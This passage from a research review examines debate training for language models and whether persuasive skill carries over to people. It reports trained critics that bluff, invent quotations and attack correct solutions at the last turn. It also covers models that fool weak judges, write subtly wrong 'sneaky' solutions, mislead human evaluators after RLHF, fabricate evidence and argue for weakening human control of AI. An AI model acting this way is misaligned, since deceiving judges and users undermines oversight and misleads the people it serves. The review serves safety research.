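Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026), in which the critic's behaviour was considerably worse. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, as both solver and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the short version of the game, the judge decided after one critique. In the long version, the solver could reply, but the critic then had the last word.

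The solutions got better throughout. With the weak judge, both versions of debate produced more accurate solvers than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. With a second judge as capable as the debaters, the methods performed about equally. But in the long game with the weak judge, the verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected correct solutions.

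The transcripts showed why. Critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or failed to meet the standard of a proof. In the long game, some critics first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" and blame the rules of the game, which let the critic speak last and gave it no reward for being honest about a good solution.

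This was a progress report, with plots from a single random seed. The team also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems, which they say is probably why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reason within that limit. These caveats are less likely to explain the critics' behaviour, particularly since Bob did similar things with a different model and judge.

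### Does the critic need to learn?

Both of those experiments trained the critic, and the critic learned to bluff. Developers could avoid this problem if an untrained critic protected the judge equally well. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, studied this possibility in 2026 using best-of-N selection. The group worries that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to check.

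For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker open model scored every debate. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers gave more weight to the critiques that lowered a solution's score most. They then imitated a trained solver by favouring the solutions that scored best under critique. This let them strengthen one side without changing the other.

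Without a critic, choosing solutions by the judge's score led to judge hacking on programming questions, as the group had feared: the solutions became more convincing but less accurate. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered judge hacking on programming and on formal proofs written in the language Lean. Adding a reply from the solver helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on the Lean proofs. Strengthening the critic did not measurably change the solver's accuracy on any of the three tasks.

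Arcadia Alignment regards this last result as inconclusive because the main analysis covered only 28 questions and the estimates became noisier as selection got stronger. No weights changed, so the critic couldn't discover a trick on one question and reuse it on the next, as Bob seems to have done with capital letters. Kenton and colleagues got a different result in preliminary training runs, where critics that did not learn were no better than no critic. They conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. A fixed critic may be enough until the solver learns what the critic misses, which probably wouldn't happen under best-of-N.

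### Better answers and worse arguments

All of these experiments rewarded the solver for the judge's approval. What differed was whether anything opposed the solver, and whether the opponent could learn:

| Experiment | Critic's reward | Who learned to mislead | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | None | Solver | Rose, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate with word limits | Judge's rejection | Mostly the critic | Rose further and held |
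| Wells and colleagues, long debate with weak judge | Judge's rejection | Critic | Rose |
| Arcadia Alignment, no critic (selection only) | None | Solver, on programming | Fell on programming, rose on puzzles |

A debater's answers can clearly improve while its arguments get worse. Debaters can learn even from a judge that rejects nearly everything, because the algorithm that Wells and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same problem, so only differences in reward matter. In the invented example, the judge misled by the critic still accepts 10% of right answers and about 3% of wrong ones, so training still favours right answers. If the judge starts rejecting everything, debaters have no difference in reward to learn from, which may be what happened when Bob had no word limit. Relying on a small difference is also risky in theory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*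 (2026) shows that errors in the judge's feedback can do disproportionate harm to learning through debate.

Kenton and colleagues accept the bad arguments because they keep only Alice's first response after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and write that he "may lie" while the method still works as intended. They also call his behaviour one of the main drawbacks they want to fix. Their position is reasonable if the aim is accurate solutions, but it answers the worry about manipulation less well, because Alice and Bob share their weights and a developer can't discard one without the other.

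### Changing the rules

Word limits have the most direct evidence of any remedy, but they also keep the critic from properly explaining subtle errors, which are the errors a weak judge most needs help with.

Extra rounds of debate have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues found that with a weak judge, a reply from Alice made verdicts hold up better and raised accuracy nearly to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply added nothing. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from rebuttals in models that had already been trained, but this is only weak evidence about their value during training, where they can make bluffing less rewarding. Alice's replies also filled up with capital letters and accusations against Bob, so both debaters were now practising bluster.

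Other proposals address the two flaws that Wells and colleagues identified. One is a large penalty when the solver can show that a critique is baseless, but someone must still recognise that it is baseless, which the weak judge was failing to do. Another is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. This would stop the critic from tailoring its last speech to the solver's, though both sides could still save their best argument for the end.

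Human debate competitions have dealt with the same problem. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post by a former school debater, recommends two rules from American policy debate, which ban new arguments in closing speeches and give the last speech to the side defending the proposal. In a reply, a researcher who works on debate suggests letting either debater give up some reward for another round, so that Alice could answer a last-minute attack if doing so was worth the lost reward. Others in the discussion think human debate is more useful as a warning, because competitors learn to exploit whatever the rules reward. Policy debaters, for example, often speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments.

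A developer could also change the judge. Wang found that more capable judges accepted fewer wrong answers, although even the best one accepted about half of them late in training. Another option is to use several judges, since a trick that works on one might fail on the others. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges on debates between finished models. Weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no arrangement significantly helped panels of language models, which are the judges a training run would use. The debaters had not trained against the panels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a panel would be harder to hack.

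Prover-estimator debate, the game designed to prevent obfuscated arguments, has been tested even less. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models to play it, but the player making the claims hardly changed its behaviour during training. Because that player learned almost nothing, the experiment can't show whether the game would teach it to mislead, even though the paper's title suggests a verdict on debate.

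## Does skill at winning debates carry over to persuading people?

No published study appears to have measured how well a model manipulates people before and after debate training. Kenton and colleagues, whose critic learned to make baseless objections, leave persuasion and deception to future work. The evidence on transfer is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from experiments that made models more persuasive by other means, usually with no opponent to answer them.

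Transfer could take four forms. A debater might persuade judges that weren't used in its training, or argue equally well about new topics. It might become more persuasive in ordinary conversation with people. It might also start trying to persuade or mislead people without being asked, which is a change in propensity and doesn't require more skill. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a model could learn tricks that fool most language models but hardly any people, or it could become pushier without changing anyone's mind.

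### Why a debater's habits might spread

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Alice and Bob shared their weights, and only the prompt determined which role the model played. Rewarding Bob for a successful bluff therefore also changed the weights used to write Alice's solutions. When a user talks to the trained model, the prompt assigns it neither role, and the training doesn't determine how much of Bob's behaviour will appear. Behaviour learned in narrow training sometimes spreads to other settings. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that learning to game a reward can make a model misaligned in other ways.

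Separate weights would let a developer delete the critic after training, but they would double the memory needed. Sharing the weights takes less memory, and the developer could then deploy the model only to propose answers, as Alice does. This protects users if prompts keep the critic's behaviour out of the proposer's role, and here they seem to have done so fairly well. With the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solutions, while Alice's solutions looked much as they did with the normal judge. But Alice got feedback on her solutions throughout, whereas debate training gives no feedback on ordinary conversation, so her behaviour is only weak evidence about how the model would treat a user.

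### New judges and new topics

Tricks learned for one judge may also fail on others. This happened to some extent with the consultants trained by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, but their debaters impressed a new judge about as much as the old one. The trend that Khan and colleagues found also held across several judges.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, found that persuasive skill trained without any debate transferred substantially between listeners. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to talk a simulated person into accepting a proposal. A larger model played this person, following a hidden profile with traits such as a dislike of being pressured. The persuader earned reward for the final decision and for progress towards it. The researchers measured progress by checking after each turn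 how likely the listener was to answer yes to three questions, including whether the persuader understood the listener's worries.

On new scenarios, the trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained competitor, Claude Haiku 4.5. On a set of 60 scenarios, its acceptance rate was 52% with the original listener, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it beat all the prompted models in the comparison with each listener. It usually first asked about the listener's concerns, then offered a concrete plan and asked for a commitment. This approach may have worked on more than one model because it is one a human salesperson might use.

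The experiment resembles debate training in using reinforcement learning against a fixed model, but nobody argued the other side and the reward didn't depend on whether a claim was true. It also provides little evidence about new topics, because the team generated the test scenarios in much the same way as the training ones. Kenton and colleagues' finding that skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems has the same limit, since those were all mathematics problems.

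### From model judges to people

The closest evidence that fooling a model can carry over to fooling people comes from an OpenAI paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems for a smaller model, the verifier, to check. The prompt assigned the writer either a helpful role, in which it was rewarded most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded most for incorrect solutions that did so. After each round, the researchers used an answer key to retrain the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the writer against the improved verifier.

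Kirchner and colleagues also showed the solutions to people working under time pressure. As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The researchers were surprised that the effect carried over to people at all. The errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler and harder for both the verifier and people to find.

Like debate training, this setup used reinforcement learning, a weaker model as judge and one set of weights for both roles. The sneaky role also resembles a debater assigned the wrong answer. But no opponent pointed out the errors, and the reward was designed to favour wrong answers, unlike in debates where debaters choose their own answers. Retraining the verifier may also matter. It probably eliminated the crude tricks and left errors subtle enough to fool a person. A judge that is never retrained might instead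 reward tricks that people would see through, such as Alice's fake endorsements.

The result is also somewhat reassuring about shared weights. The same model became clearer in one role while becoming more deceptive in the other, so a prompt can keep two opposite behaviors separate. As with Alice and Bob, though, both roles were being trained.

Models can also learn to deceive without being asked to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models on an imperfect reward for question answering and programming, and the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. Models rewarded for correct answers instead became more accurate, and people's mistaken approvals rose much less. This suggests that the deception came more from the flawed reward than from reinforcement learning itself. Debaters are also trained on a flawed reward, the judge's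 decision, but unlike these models they face an opponent.

### Rewarding changes of mind

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, directly measured how persuasion training changes models' influence on people. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models and reported their opinions before and after. Post-training, which is further training after a model's initial training on text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

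Their more successful method was a form of best-of-N. The team trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and the scoring model chose one. With two open Llama models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points on average, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The smaller Llama model shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6. Training the models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, which did change their weights, made them more accurate but not detectably more persuasive.

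This study used real people and a reward for persuading them, but the successful method did not change the persuader's weights, and nobody rebutted the persuader's claims. The loss of accuracy also seems to have been mostly a side effect of making more factual claims. Models were more persuasive when they made more of them, and the conditions with more claims tended to have a larger share of false ones. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Debate could counter this because an opponent can attack false claims and a word limit restricts how many claims fit into a speech.

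### Competing for an audience

The models in an experiment by El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had rivals, which brings it closer to debate. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between two competing messages, and the researchers trained the model to write more like the winner. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. That version gave these results, with the gain showing how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained self rose above 50%:

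| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. The abstract reports relative increases, which make the effect sound larger. The change from 2.3% to 2.6%, for instance, is given as a 14% rise. The abstract also combines results from different runs. For example, it puts Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a Qwen run in which votes rose only 2.4 points.

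El and Zou found evidence that some persuasive skill learned from simulated audiences carries over to real people, though they tested only sales. When people chose between pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

The setup is closer to reading two consultants side by side than to a debate, because the rivals could not rebut each other. Each wrote its message without seeing the other's, and the audience saw only the two messages. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. An opponent allowed to reply could have pointed this out.

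But rebuttal might not remove the pressure to invent evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model had to persuade a listener using only the evidence it was given. Reinforcement learning increased its use of misleading strategies, including fabricated evidence, and the increase was larger with listeners who were harder to persuade. A good opponent also makes a judge harder to persuade. That could encourage fabrication or make it fail more often, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger in a debate.

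### Persuading without being asked

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) studied a model's propensity to persuade people without being told to. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing every argument in the dataset that was written to deceive. Simulated users then told the model that they doubted various claims, and another model judged whether it tried to convince them.

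Practice at honest persuasion made the model much more likely to argue for conspiracy theories, but only slightly more likely to argue for plainly harmful claims, such as ones endorsing kidnapping. Attempts to persuade users rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy claims, from 25% to 33% for claims about weakening human control of AI, and from 0% to 4% for plainly harmful claims. Training the model instead on the replies of an "evil" character raised attempts to 70% for conspiracy claims and 82% for plainly harmful ones.

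These figures count attempts to persuade, and the study didn't measure whether anyone would have changed their mind. It also covers only one model and one persuasion dataset. The training examples looked like ordinary chat, with a claim as the user's message and a one-sided argument as the reply, so the model may just have learned to argue for whatever claim came up. Debaters are told in their prompt that they are in a debate, which might make the habit less likely to spread to ordinary chat. On the other hand, debaters with assigned sides also practise defending false answers, which Chang and colleagues tried to exclude from their training data. Their study is the strongest evidence that training in persuasion can change what a model does unprompted, but the model was trained by imitation, with no judge or reward for winning.

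### Signs of a limit

More training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people in the US each read short texts from one source on ten political questions. The trained models all started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had first trained on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. One model had no further training, another was also trained on persuasive arguments, and a third had both that training and preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the more persuasive of two arguments.

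Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in people's opinions by d = 0.30, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between people. A second stage, preference optimisation, added only d = 0.03. This stage resembles the way Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters, so its small effect suggests, at first sight, that rewarding the more convincing argument adds little.

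But the evidence for such a limit is weak. The preference stage reused the data from the previous stage, whereas debaters keep producing new arguments as they train. With about 175 people in each group, the result is compatible with a true effect as large as roughly d = 0.24. Dalmiere and colleagues say it doesn't show that the two models are equally persuasive. Their readers couldn't reply to the texts, and texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral ones, so the setup may not have been very sensitive. Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the reverse in conversations, where imitation had no detectable effect and choosing the more persuasive reply helped. Neither study tested reinforcement learning against an opponent.

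### Models that already persuade well

Debate training might also add little because current models are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had models and people compete to change strangers' opinions in text chats. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were used as released and prompted to provide information. The models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. In follow-up surveys five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

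The 2025 experiments also support the idea that little is left to gain. Choosing the most persuasive of several replies added only about 0.6 points on average for leading commercial models, much less than for the open ones. But this method can only choose among replies that a model already produces, while reinforcement learning can make new kinds of reply common. In the same experiments, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Both differences apparently came from the developer's ordinary post-training, which suggests that an already persuasive model can still become more persuasive.

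Models may also have more room to improve at the kind of argument debate training rewards. The models in the 2026 study wrote about 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they did no better than coached debaters. The word limits on Bob's critiques gave Bob practice at persuading in short messages, where models had no advantage over expert humans.

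The human debaters, who averaged almost nine years of competitive experience, moved opinions by 8.3 points. People without that background, whom the researchers had selected through a persuasion tournament, moved them by 7.2. The debaters had also chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. This rough comparison suggests that years of competitive debating make people little more persuasive in conversation than talented amateurs, although a model trained on far more debates might differ.

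The argument from existing ability applies only to skill. If a model can already out-persuade experts, even a small increase in its propensity to persuade or mislead could matter more than a further gain in skill. People in the 2026 study, who had no opposing debater to help them, were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.
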